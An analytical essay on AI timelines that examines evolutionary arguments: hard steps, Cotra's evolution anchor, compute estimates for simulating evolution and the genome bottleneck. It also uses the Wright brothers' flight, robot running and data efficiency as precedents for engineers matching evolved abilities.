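*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) analysed the timing of several major transitions, including the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. It concluded that the expected waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The claim about many orders of magnitude is weaker, because once a step is hard enough, the histories in which it happens in time look the same however hard it is. The dates therefore can't distinguish an expected wait of a hundred billion years from one of a hundred trillion, so the largest estimates must depend heavily on the range of waits that the analysis initially considered plausible.

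Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They examined the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They accept that the gaps between these candidates, which average 0.84 billion years, are much as the model predicts. The gaps are somewhat more regular than the model predicts, varying by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years when Hanson's figure of 76% implies a spread of more than 0.6 billion, but five steps are too few to support a strong conclusion.

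The main reason to think these steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give three other explanations for that.

The first is lost evidence. The ancestors of plants and most algae acquired the structures that carry out photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had independently done something very similar about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know about them.

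Competition is another explanation. Two groups of microbes that live on light use different molecules to capture it, and one analysis suggests that together they leave no room for a third. Successful organisms can also destroy the conditions that produced them. For example, life probably began without oxygen and then filled the air with it.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans appeared so late because the environment had to change first, over geological time, rather than because the steps were improbable. This challenges Carter's assumption that the pace of evolution has nothing to do with the planet. They say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but haven't disproved it.

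Mills and colleagues' case is strongest for humans, who clearly could not have lived without much more oxygen than the early Earth had. It is weaker for the oldest steps. They suggest that photosynthesis may not have been possible until the seas cooled below about 70°C, but many climate modellers think the early seas were already much cooler than that. The oxygen also came from photosynthesis, so if photosynthesis was a hard step, the long wait for breathable air was partly a result of that difficulty. Mills and colleagues accept that an improbable change in the environment would amount to a geological version of the hard-steps model.

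According to Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange*, the physicist Paul Davies thinks the case is "far from proven either way", and the astrobiologist Michael Wong thinks the analysis is inconclusive but about as good as anyone can do now. Watson agrees that the basic model ignores environmental delays, and has worked on a version that includes them. He still prefers hard steps, partly because they explain why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. This is only modest support for hard steps, because we have searched so little of the sky.

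Astronomers may eventually be able to settle this question with telescopes. If Mills and colleagues are right, many older Earth-like planets should have plenty of oxygen in their air. Watson expects to find signs only of simple life, like the life on Earth before oxygen built up.

Whether hard steps exist hardly matters for AI timelines, because on either view, the number of years before a brain feature appeared doesn't tell us how difficult it was to evolve. If hard steps exist, they took about the same time regardless of their difficulty. Otherwise, the waits mostly reflect how slowly the planet changed.

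### What an engineer can learn from a duration

How long an ability has existed is different from how long evolution took to find it, but people who argue from slowness often confuse the two. Mammals have been learning from experience for about 200 million years. That is a minimum age for the ability, because octopuses and bees learn too. We can't infer from it how many generations evolution took to produce the first animal that could learn.

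These objections weaken Erdil's theory less than they weaken premise 4, because his theory is about the time since an ability appeared. The selection effect influences that period much less, at least for improvements our existence didn't depend on. Filled niches and weak selection still matter, so he asks how strongly selection acted as well as for how long.

To judge how hard a feature was for evolution to find, an engineer needs to know when its preconditions were in place, how many generations followed, how strongly selection favoured it, and how many lineages evolved it independently. The number of lineages is often the easiest to find out and the most informative. Complex learning and tool use evolved independently at least twice within about 560 million years of a worm-like ancestor. This sets a rough upper limit on the search evolution needed from that starting point, though the true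 search could have been a tiny fraction of it. Repeating even those 560 million years of evolution on a computer could take far too much computing power.

If an ability evolved only once, we can't use the evolutionary record to put a limit on how unlikely it was. Language may be such an ability, and it could have been among the least likely things evolution ever produced. Engineers still built fluent chatbots by training neural networks on text people had written.

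## Do engineers have to repeat evolution's search?

Engineers avoided one long search by training chatbots on text written by people, whose brains evolution had already built. But engineers may want a feature that they can't get this way. If they could find it only by searching as evolution did, they would have to run something like evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power that would take.

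### The cost of running evolution on a computer

A genetic algorithm has to test every design it tries, and testing a brain design means simulating an animal while it grows, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, which is too high for many small insects that have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

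They then imagined a computer that gets through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than life did:

speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × operations per second per neuron × 10⁹

An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The cost per neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second per neuron | Speed needed (operations per second) |
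|---|---|---|
| Simplified model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Realistic neuron divided into many parts | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

The paper prints the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The top figure is right, but the paper's inputs give 10³⁴ for the bottom one. This correction strengthens the paper's claim that even a century of progress wouldn't close the gap. The fastest computer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply the K computer's speed by about 10¹⁵, to 10³¹. The claim is therefore borderline for the printed range and clearly true for the corrected one.

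Computers in 2026 are still far too slow to repeat evolution's search. Erdil compares the H100, an AI chip, to a human brain, which he puts at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. At 10¹⁵ per chip, a data centre with a million H100s would reach 10²¹ operations per second if they all worked perfectly together. It would need to be ten trillion times faster to finish even the least computationally demanding version of the search within a year.

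### Cotra's evolution anchor

The same idea appears in Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to guess how much computation the training would take. The largest, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal brains have ever done. She put the time since the first neurons at about 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ operations per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment:

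10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

(Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten mistakenly gives this anchor as 10⁴⁵.) Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's is a number per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a machine running at their corrected minimum of 10³⁴ operations per second would perform 3 × 10⁴¹ in a year. The two estimates agree to within a factor of about three, though this is partly luck, because Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neuron model would multiply their total by ten billion. The imaginary data centre with a million H100s would take about three trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

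Cotra gave a 10% chance that training with the methods of 2020 would take roughly this much computation, a 10% chance that it would take more, and an 80% chance that it would take less. She thought someone could reasonably raise the chance of it taking more to 25%, but she couldn't see a case for 50%. Her model assumed that if training did take more, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

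One reason she expected training to take less computation was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10²³ operations, which at her rate is a hundredth of a second of evolution. If engineers were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. The comparison is telling, but AlphaStar learned only one game, and its training didn't have to discover how to learn because people had written its learning method.

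The anchor had little effect on Cotra's central date. Alexander found that her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecast based only on the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that plans over hours or days, gives almost the same answer. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly for reasons unrelated to evolution: AI had progressed surprisingly fast, she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and she thought training on short tasks might be enough. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She has since joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering from just a month earlier already felt "much too conservative".

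### Does the estimate leave out the world?

Both estimates count only the computation in animals' brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that simulated neurons need an environment to respond to. A computer that trains a Go program has to keep track of the board as well as the network, and a computer that reran evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well as their brains.

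The extra computation depends on how detailed that world has to be. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 500 billion operations per second. Running one copy for the whole of evolution would add almost nothing to Cotra's total, but one copy couldn't hold 10²¹ worms. The first three rows below combine his figure with Cotra's figures for time and population.

| Simulated world | Extra operations |
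|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| One copy for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface | 10⁴¹ |
| One copy for every worm | 5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| One operation per second for every relevant atom | 10⁶⁰ |

The last row comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence.) The essay argues that neurons have no special status in natural selection. Selection acts on genes through the survival of whole animals, so hearts, guts and the weather matter as much as thoughts. The essay gives an estimate of 10⁷⁰, but its assumptions (10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, a factor of a million for everything else, and 10¹⁶ seconds) multiply to 10⁶⁰.

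The atomic figure is far too high as a forecast of what engineers will have to do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that AI programs already learn in very abstract worlds, such as games and symbolic mathematics. A world designed to reward reasoning might well produce intelligence faster than a faithful copy of nature. But the objection is fair against anyone who treats 10⁴¹ as a firm ceiling, because brains evolved in a physical world that nobody had to simulate, and nobody knows how much of it they needed. Sempere himself thought it should move most people's timelines only slightly.

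Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to estimate this missing computation but gave up after spending about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve. They also realised that even a good answer would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which was supposed to rest on what evolution actually did, because the answer would depend on speculation about what might have been enough.

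### How much of the search could engineers skip?

Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and that alone made its search wasteful. It kept producing mutations that had always been fatal, and it couldn't use the effects of one mutation to predict those of a similar one. An engineer running an artificial version could avoid those mutations, make those predictions, and set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. Cotra adds that the world's population of 10²¹ worms depends on the food supply, not on how many a search needs, and she thinks a far smaller population would probably do. Survival in the wild is also a noisy test of intelligence, because a clever animal can easily die in a flood.

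Engineers can also study brains and copy a principle without retracing the steps that led to it. They can skip some problems entirely. A large part of evolution's search may have gone into the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, which engineers don't need to reproduce because computers run on electricity.

A third saving comes from learning more from each trial. An animal's life gives natural selection very little information, roughly the number of offspring it left. Backpropagation computes which way to adjust every weight in a network after a single example. For a network with a billion weights, changing one weight at a time to get the same information would take about a billion trials, whereas backpropagation takes only about as much computation as running the network a few times. Brains also learn much faster than genes change. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for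 the sharp left turn*, calculates that a brain making just two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion of them in a twenty-year generation, while selection changes the mix of genes only once, and slightly.

Shulman and Bostrom think that savings like the first two could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures. Whether the search is feasible depends on which is right. For the data centre with a million H100s to finish in a year, the computation would have to fall by 13 orders of magnitude for the least demanding version of the search and by 23 for the most detailed. A reduction of 5 would leave the data centre a hundred million times too slow for even the least demanding version, and a reduction of 10 would leave it a thousand times too slow. A reduction of 25 would be more than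 enough for every version.

The range is so wide partly because independent savings multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers can save in five separate ways, each by a factor of between ten and 100,000. The total saving is then between 10⁵ and 10²⁵. Some of the savings may also overlap, since a cleaner test of intelligence would help make a smaller population sufficient.

More research might narrow some of these factors, but the largest unknown is how good designs are distributed among all possible designs. A clever search could skip nearly everything evolution did if small improvements lead steadily from a worm's nervous system to a capable brain, but it would have to try a vast number of designs if good ones are rare and isolated. We have no second history of life, with smaller populations or better tests, to compare with ours. Ours may also have been unusually lucky, because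 only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study them. Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate that correcting for this could raise the computation needed by as much as a millionfold.

### What fits in a genome

The size of the human genome shows what kind of thing evolution was searching for. DNA is written in four chemical letters, so each letter carries two bits of information. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Erdil's article gives 400 megabytes, which is too low. The three gigabytes that Patel mentions in his interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* would be right only if each letter took a whole byte.) A human brain has some 100 trillion synapses, so:

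6 × 10⁹ bits ÷ 10¹⁴ synapses = 0.00006 bits per synapse

The genome has one bit for every 17,000 synapses, but recording just whether a synapse is strong or weak takes one bit. If each synapse needs eight bits, as Erdil supposes, a full list would fill 100 terabytes, more than 130,000 times the size of the genome. Much of our DNA also has nothing to do with brains, and we share a significant part of it with plants. This limit on how much the genome can specify about the brain is called the genome bottleneck.

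A short rule can still produce a large and orderly structure, so the bottleneck doesn't mean babies are born blank. In the interview, Andrej Karpathy gives the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. The limit hardly applies to very small animals. The best-studied nematode has only about 7,500 synapses, and its genome could easily list them all. But for a brain like ours, evolution must have produced a learner, with a layout, some learning rules and some instincts, in which experience sets most of the connections.

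This weakens the third saving described above. Backpropagation is extremely good at setting connections, but animals' connections were mostly set during their own lifetimes. Evolution searched for the system that does the learning, and an engineer can't assume that backpropagation will speed up that search by the same amount.

It also suggests that the design to be found is fairly small. Another of Cotra's six anchors, based on this idea, assumes a system that does as much computation as a brain but has only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports her central estimate for it as 10³³ operations, a hundred million times less than the evolution anchor. She gave this anchor a 10% chance. She argued that if such compact designs were easy to find, it would have cost about $2.25 million to train a system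 about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain that could quickly learn new video games, but nobody had built one by 2020.

The genomic bottleneck limits how much information engineers would have to specify, but we can infer little from it about how long they would need to find that information. A short password can take centuries to guess, and 6 billion bits allow far more possible genomes than any search could try.

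### Who designs the learner?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training of an AI system, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained system. In this comparison, the engineers take the place of evolution.

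He accepts that automated search will play some part, for instance in choosing how many layers a network should have. But he rejects the idea that search will do most of the design work and produce a general intelligence whose workings nobody understands. His main evidence is that people wrote every well-known learning algorithm, including the complicated one that trained AlphaStar, except perhaps for the values of some settings.

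He explains this pattern by arguing that automated search works well for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for anyone to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A search can test such a program millions of times, and the program has to capture a great many details about what trucks look like. A single test of a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but people can write these algorithms themselves because the principles behind them are simple and general, such as that things seen before are likely to appear again.

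Byrnes argues that evolution could have taken billions of years even if learning algorithms are simple, because a technological species also needs a big enough brain, suitable goals and a culture full of ideas. Early humans had little reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, or to listen if nobody was sharing. An AI system, by contrast, can start with a library of human ideas. This is a plausible reason why a capable learner might have existed for a long time without producing a technological species, but it doesn't tell us how hard the learner was to find.

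If Byrnes is right, the relevant amount of computation is closer to a lifetime's than to evolution's. Cotra puts a lifetime at 10²⁴ operations, or 32 years at 10¹⁵ per second. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³. If training runs have since grown 3.6-fold a year, as in the corrected figures that Alexander reports, one in 2026 would use around 2 × 10²⁶, or 200 lifetimes. Computing power would then no longer be the obstacle, and the date would depend on when somebody thinks of the right algorithm. Byrnes's argument doesn't let us predict that. It could be next year, but if the idea is obscure, decades of faster chips might not help much. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight, partly because companies could already afford that much computation in 2020 and hadn't produced transformative AI. Byrnes would answer that they didn't yet have the algorithm.

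Karpathy told Patel that he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Evolution gives an animal a great deal before it has any experience, but Karpathy doesn't know how to run evolution. In his view, imitating internet documents is a practical substitute that gives a model enough built-in knowledge and ability for other kinds of training to work.

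Patel objected that this isn't what evolution does. Because of the genome bottleneck, evolution can't pass on much knowledge, so it supplies a method for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining seems to supply the knowledge directly. Karpathy agreed that the distinction matters, but he thinks pretraining does both. As a model absorbs facts, it also develops general procedures, including the ability to learn a new pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights. He suspects that the facts hinder the model, and would like to remove most of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

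That ability complicates Byrnes's argument, because people wrote the training method but an automated search found the procedure that models use to learn from a prompt. Byrnes considers this case and sets it aside because he thinks GPT-3's kind of learning isn't sufficient for general intelligence. He may be right, but the example still shows that a search can find a useful way of learning with far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations, at least when it has human writing to learn from.

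Karpathy's comparison therefore also favours shorter timelines than the evolution anchor, but for a different reason. Text already contains many of the search's results, so developers can skip most of the search without first inventing the brain's learning algorithm. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, fits this view well. A million H100s running for a year would have done less than a trillionth of the computation in Cotra's anchor, so Claude can't have needed anything close to a rerun of evolution to learn mathematics at that level.

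But this shortcut works only for abilities that leave enough traces in what people write. For other abilities, developers would need to work out the design themselves, as Byrnes expects, or run their own search. How much searching evolution did matters most for a feature that developers can't work out and AI can't learn from human data. If transformative AI depends on such a feature, it could take a very long time to arrive.

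## How good a precedent is the invention of flight?

Kokotajlo's positive evidence for short timelines comes from aeroplanes, the best-known case of engineers matching an evolved ability without repeating evolution's search. He imagines a similar argument about flight in the late nineteenth century. An optimist expects flying machines within a few years of engines matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. A pessimist replies that birds soar for miles without flapping, that nobody knows how they steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. The optimist was right, and Kokotajlo thinks an optimist who forecasts AI from network size and training time may be right too.

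### Engines and bird muscle

Halfway through his first draft, Kokotajlo checked his guess about power per unit weight by looking up the Wright brothers' engine, whose figure was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, mainly from before 1910. On the graph of these engines, power per unit weight rises over time, and powered flight begins at about the point where engines match bird muscle.

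The website page *1903 Engine* lists the Wrights' motor at 12 horsepower and 180 pounds (81.6 kilograms). A horsepower is about 746 watts, so:

12 × 746 ÷ 81.6 ≈ 110 watts per kilogram

According to *Wright Engines & Props*, that weight includes water and oil, but the power dropped somewhat as the engine heated up. Kokotajlo shows bird muscle as a bar on the graph but doesn't state its value. Bird flight muscle typically produces roughly 100 watts per kilogram in steady flight and several times that in short bursts such as take-off. The Wrights' engine therefore matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle in steady flight, but not during take-off.

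Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many early engines. Kokotajlo is fairly confident that this doesn't matter, because somebody would probably have remarked on an engine far better than its rivals. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine was only half of that weight, which would make the true power-to-weight ratios about twice as high, but the two best steam engines on the graph don't need this correction. The bird figure comes from a single species. He says that doubling or halving it would leave the graph looking much the same. This is true of the trend over many decades, but the year when the lines crossed would change.

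### What aircraft did without

Kokotajlo lists several abilities of birds that aeroplanes didn't need: flapping, soaring, flying on very little energy, and taking off from rough ground. The Wrights launched their machine from a track. When they invited reporters to see it in 1904, the wind was light, the engine ran badly, and the machine slid off the end of the track without rising.

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) estimates that a wandering albatross can carry a kilogram about 2.2 metres on a joule of energy, while the Wright Flyer could carry it about 0.04 metres. The first aeroplane was therefore roughly fifty times less efficient than the albatross.

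The Wrights could not do without control in the air. Wilbur Wright said so in a lecture to American engineers in September 1901, published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. Builders already knew how to make adequate wings and engines, he argued, and once someone solved balance and steering, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He cited a machine weighing 8,000 pounds that had lifted itself off the ground and reached 30 to 40 miles an hour, but failed because nobody could balance or steer it. (The printed text dates this to 1884, but also puts it nearly eight years earlier, which fits the steam-powered machine that Hiram Maxim tested in the 1890s.)

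*The Early History of the Airplane* describes how the Wright brothers learned to control their aircraft. Earlier builders wanted machines that righted themselves. Some put the weight far below the wings, much as Kokotajlo did with his imaginary aircraft, which made their machines swing like pendulums. Others raised the wing tips to form a shallow V, which steadied a machine in calm air but upset it in wind. The glider pilot Otto Lilienthal balanced by shifting his body. That couldn't work for large machines, because gusts push harder on bigger wings while the pilot's weight stays the same.

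The Wright brothers gave up on automatic balance. They let the pilot twist the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, using the force of the wind to correct a tilt. But on their 1901 glider, the wing at the steeper angle sometimes sank, because the extra air resistance slowed it down. A fixed fin at the back made this worse, and they eventually solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting.

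The glider also produced far less lift than the published tables of air pressure predicted, so the Wright brothers made their own tables. They measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees, then made almost 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902. They made their first powered flights in December 1903, and the longest lasted 59 seconds. Even after that, their machines sometimes tipped over in a turn whatever the pilot did.

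Control therefore met the necessity condition. It failed the achievability condition, because two brothers who supported themselves with a bicycle business largely solved it within about five years of their first glider. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that in the summer of 1901 Wilbur, discouraged by the glider, predicted that people would fly one day but not within his lifetime. He knew which feature was missing but greatly overestimated how long it would take to develop.

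### Who flew first, and when

Kokotajlo had heard from a friend that the Wrights succeeded because they studied birds and experimented tirelessly. He concluded from his graph that this explains only why the Wrights were first, and that engines determined the decade in which flight was invented.

The history of the brothers' engine partly supports him. Hobbs, an aircraft engine designer, finds in his 1971 study *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* that they treated power as secondary and put it off until they had settled the design of the aircraft. They started work on the engine just before Christmas 1902 and flew with it within a year. They could leave it so late only because other people had spent decades improving engines. Two equally gifted brothers in 1860 could have learned to glide, but they would have had no engine light enough to keep them in the air.

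But engines were good enough some time before anyone flew. In the 1901 lecture, Wilbur said several builders had already made motors weighing nine pounds per horsepower, half the maximum he thought a flying machine could allow. That is about 180 watts per kilogram, well above the 110 of the engine the Wrights flew with two years later. Samuel Langley's machine had an engine of about 52 horsepower, far more powerful than the Wrights', but it fell into the Potomac River nine days before their first flight. If Maxim's machine shows that power was sufficient by about 1894, the remaining problems took another nine years to solve. That is close enough to support a claim about decades, but longer than the "few years" that Kokotajlo's optimist allows for working out the details.

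Power and insight are also hard to separate. The Wrights spent months working out a theory of propellers, and their first pair turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved. Making a propeller a third more efficient helps as much as making the engine a third more powerful, so a graph of engines alone leaves out part of the improvement in effective power.

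The claim about decades depends on how long flight would have taken without the Wrights, which a graph of engines can't show. Alberto Santos-Dumont made short powered flights in Paris in 1906, which suggests a delay of only a few years, but news of the Wrights' gliders had reached France by then, so he isn't a fully independent case. Kokotajlo is probably right about the decade, but mainly because many people were working on the problem and control turned out to be manageable. A harder control problem could have delayed flight for much longer without changing the engine graph.

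### One case, chosen afterwards

A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence from one case can be. Suppose someone starts with no idea what fraction of evolved abilities behave like flight, picks one at random, and finds that it does. The rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, gives the chance that the next one will too:

(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 2/3

That is up from 1/2 before they looked. If they picked flight because they already knew it had worked out well, the figure stays at 1/2, since they would have found a success whatever the true fraction was.

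Kokotajlo deserves some credit for predicting the engine data before he saw them, but he made the prediction more than a century after engineers learned what flight requires. The engineers who concentrated on power in the 1890s, Maxim and Langley, both failed to fly, which shows that engine power was not sufficient.

Matching bird muscle wasn't strictly necessary either. Kokotajlo notes that human muscle at its best delivers only about a tenth as much power per kilogram as a bird's. Yet the Gossamer Albatross, one of the aircraft in AI Impacts' comparison, crossed the English Channel with a person pedalling, because better materials and a better design let it fly with a much weaker motor. The designs of 1903 happened to need roughly the power per kilogram of bird muscle, so the close match on the graph is partly a coincidence. Similarly, the human-lifetime milestone, a brain-sized network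 trained for a lifetime, is a natural point of comparison, but AI could need much less or much more.

Another difference is that the invention of flight is dated from its first demonstration, while transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. The Wrights' first flight, in 1903, lasted 12 seconds, and aircraft took decades to change how most people travelled, so the aviation equivalent of transformative AI would come well after that flight. Part of the delay came from building airports and factories, which software needs less of, but part came from engineering.

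### Brooks and the Boeing 747

Brooks drew a very different lesson from the same history in his 1987 essay on intelligence without representation. In his parable, researchers from the 1890s, when artificial flight is the fashionable subject, travel by time machine to the 1980s. They spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747, go home certain that flight is possible on a grand scale, and start copying what they saw. They make great progress with sloping seats and double-paned windows, and believe they will succeed once they work out what plastics are.

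The cabin stands for the parts of human intelligence that people notice in themselves, such as reasoning and language. Brooks thought AI researchers were copying these while ignoring the equivalent of what keeps the plane in the air. He advised starting with simple but complete creatures, and the Wrights' approach was closer to that than to Kokotajlo's emphasis on power. They learned to control a simple glider in real wind before adding an engine, while the builders who started with power crashed or gave up.

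The parable is also a problem for anyone who argues from a list of brain features. A visitor who listed everything in a 747 would have no way to tell which items it needed to fly, and a neuroscientist with a list of what brains have and machines lack is in much the same position. The parable is equally a problem for Kokotajlo, who has to assume that size and training time are essential, like a plane's engines, rather than incidental, like its seats.

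In Brooks's story, a few of the time travellers had glimpsed an engine with its cover off and could think about little else. This was a joke about the connectionists, the researchers who worked on neural networks. Neural networks went on to produce nearly all of today's leading AI, so the connectionists seem to have been looking at the right part.

### Other machines with biological models

A better test would take many abilities that both evolution and engineers have produced, and count how many followed the same pattern as flight. Kokotajlo asked for such a study and said that if flight proved typical, he would regard that as strong evidence for short timelines. AI Impacts, a research group, set out to compare evolution with engineering across different problems, but its index of these comparisons lists only the energy efficiency of flight. Nobody appears to have published the full count,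 so it is unclear how typical flight is.

Even for flight, whether animals or machines do better depends on the measure and on which machines are in the sample. These are some of AI Impacts' central estimates. The Zephyr S is a light, solar-powered aircraft with no crew.

| | Metres per joule for each kilogram | Metres per kilojoule for the whole flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
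| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

AI Impacts' original comparison, from December 2020, left out the Zephyr and found the best animal ahead on both measures. *flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, concluded that "Evolution mostly won". Adding the Zephyr in 2022 put engineers about fifty times ahead on the first measure, though the butterfly kept a lead of about two hundred times on the second. Because one extra machine reversed the result on the first measure, the comparison is not a sound basis for a general rule. AI Impacts also chose the sample informally, and it has only two animals and ten machines, none of which evolved or was built purely to save energy.

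Running fits the pattern of flight in one respect. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) finds that the top speed of most four-legged robots roughly follows the power of their motors. Control also matters, since another team raised the top speed of Spot, a commercial robot, from 3.8 to 5.2 metres a second by making the simulation match the real robot more closely.

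In August 2026, a humanoid robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). A few days later, the time was down to 8.86 seconds (ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026). But Popa found roboticists unimpressed, because they consider sprinting the easy part (*A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, 2026). Engineers have surpassed people in speed, the obvious measure, but still have harder problems to solve.

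A 2024 review in *Science Robotics* by Sam Burden and his co-authors suggests why. They compared animals and robots on five subsystems needed for running: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots* quotes their finding that, "with few exceptions", the engineered parts were as good as the biological ones or better. But animals were far ahead in agility, range and robustness, which Burden's team attributes to how well the animals' parts work together.

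In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, Burden (2024) notes that an animal's metabolism would carry a runner about ten times as far as petrol and nearly a hundred times as far as batteries, so energy explains part of the difference in range if the runner can't refuel. Animals also have sensors all over their bodies. But he argues that even if a robot had perfect information about its body and surroundings, engineers wouldn't know how to make it run as well as an animal. He was also struck by a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures, and can still fly and find hosts with the few hundred that remain.

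If this is right, running is a counterexample to the simplest reading of flight, which is that an ability soon follows once engineers match the components. Engineers matched nearly every component of running animals, including the obvious ones, but robots didn't run as well as animals within a few years. The review predates the latest robots, so the gap has probably narrowed. It could close quickly, but nobody could have predicted when by measuring motors or chips.

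Solar panels are another partial success. They capture a larger share of the energy in sunlight than leaves do, but they can't build and repair themselves out of air, water and soil as plants can. Whether engineers have caught up depends on whether the goal is electricity, which is enough for most purposes, or a machine that grows.

Cotra had to make a similar comparison for computation. According to Scott Alexander, quoted on the wiki page *Paul Christiano*, she combined a document by Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with a comparison between AI systems and animals of similar computing power. AlphaStar, for instance, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed about as impressive, though Alexander questioned what the two were supposed to be impressive at. She settled on a penalty of a factor of ten, so that a human-level AI would need 10¹⁶ operations per second where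 a brain needs 10¹⁵. While computing power is growing quickly, this penalty delays a forecast by only a few years. But it assumes that AI falls short of brains by being less efficient, as the Wright Flyer was less efficient than the albatross. If the problem is instead that nobody yet knows how to combine good parts, as with running robots, ten times as much computation might not make up the difference.

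## Learning from little data

Cotra's tenfold penalty was for using computation inefficiently. AI systems lag much further behind people in data efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Kokotajlo used data efficiency as his worked example because he thought critics could make a decent case that it met both of his conditions: transformative AI needs it, and engineers won't achieve it soon.

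He began with a weak version of the argument: people learn from far less data than AI does, and a person who learned as slowly as an AI system would be severely disabled, so transformative AI is not near. Kokotajlo replied that a bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would probably die quickly, yet aeroplanes work. The weak version shows that data efficiency matters to people, but not that a machine needs it.

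He then built a stronger version, inspired by Cotra's report. Some work, such as answering calls or driving lorries, comes with plenty of data, but automating it wouldn't transform the world. Transformative AI would have to do things like manage companies, lead armies, design new chips and write papers on AI theory. An AI that learned slowly would need so much experience of such a job that the world would have changed before it became competent, and it would have made many damaging mistakes along the way. Transformative AI would therefore have to be data-efficient.

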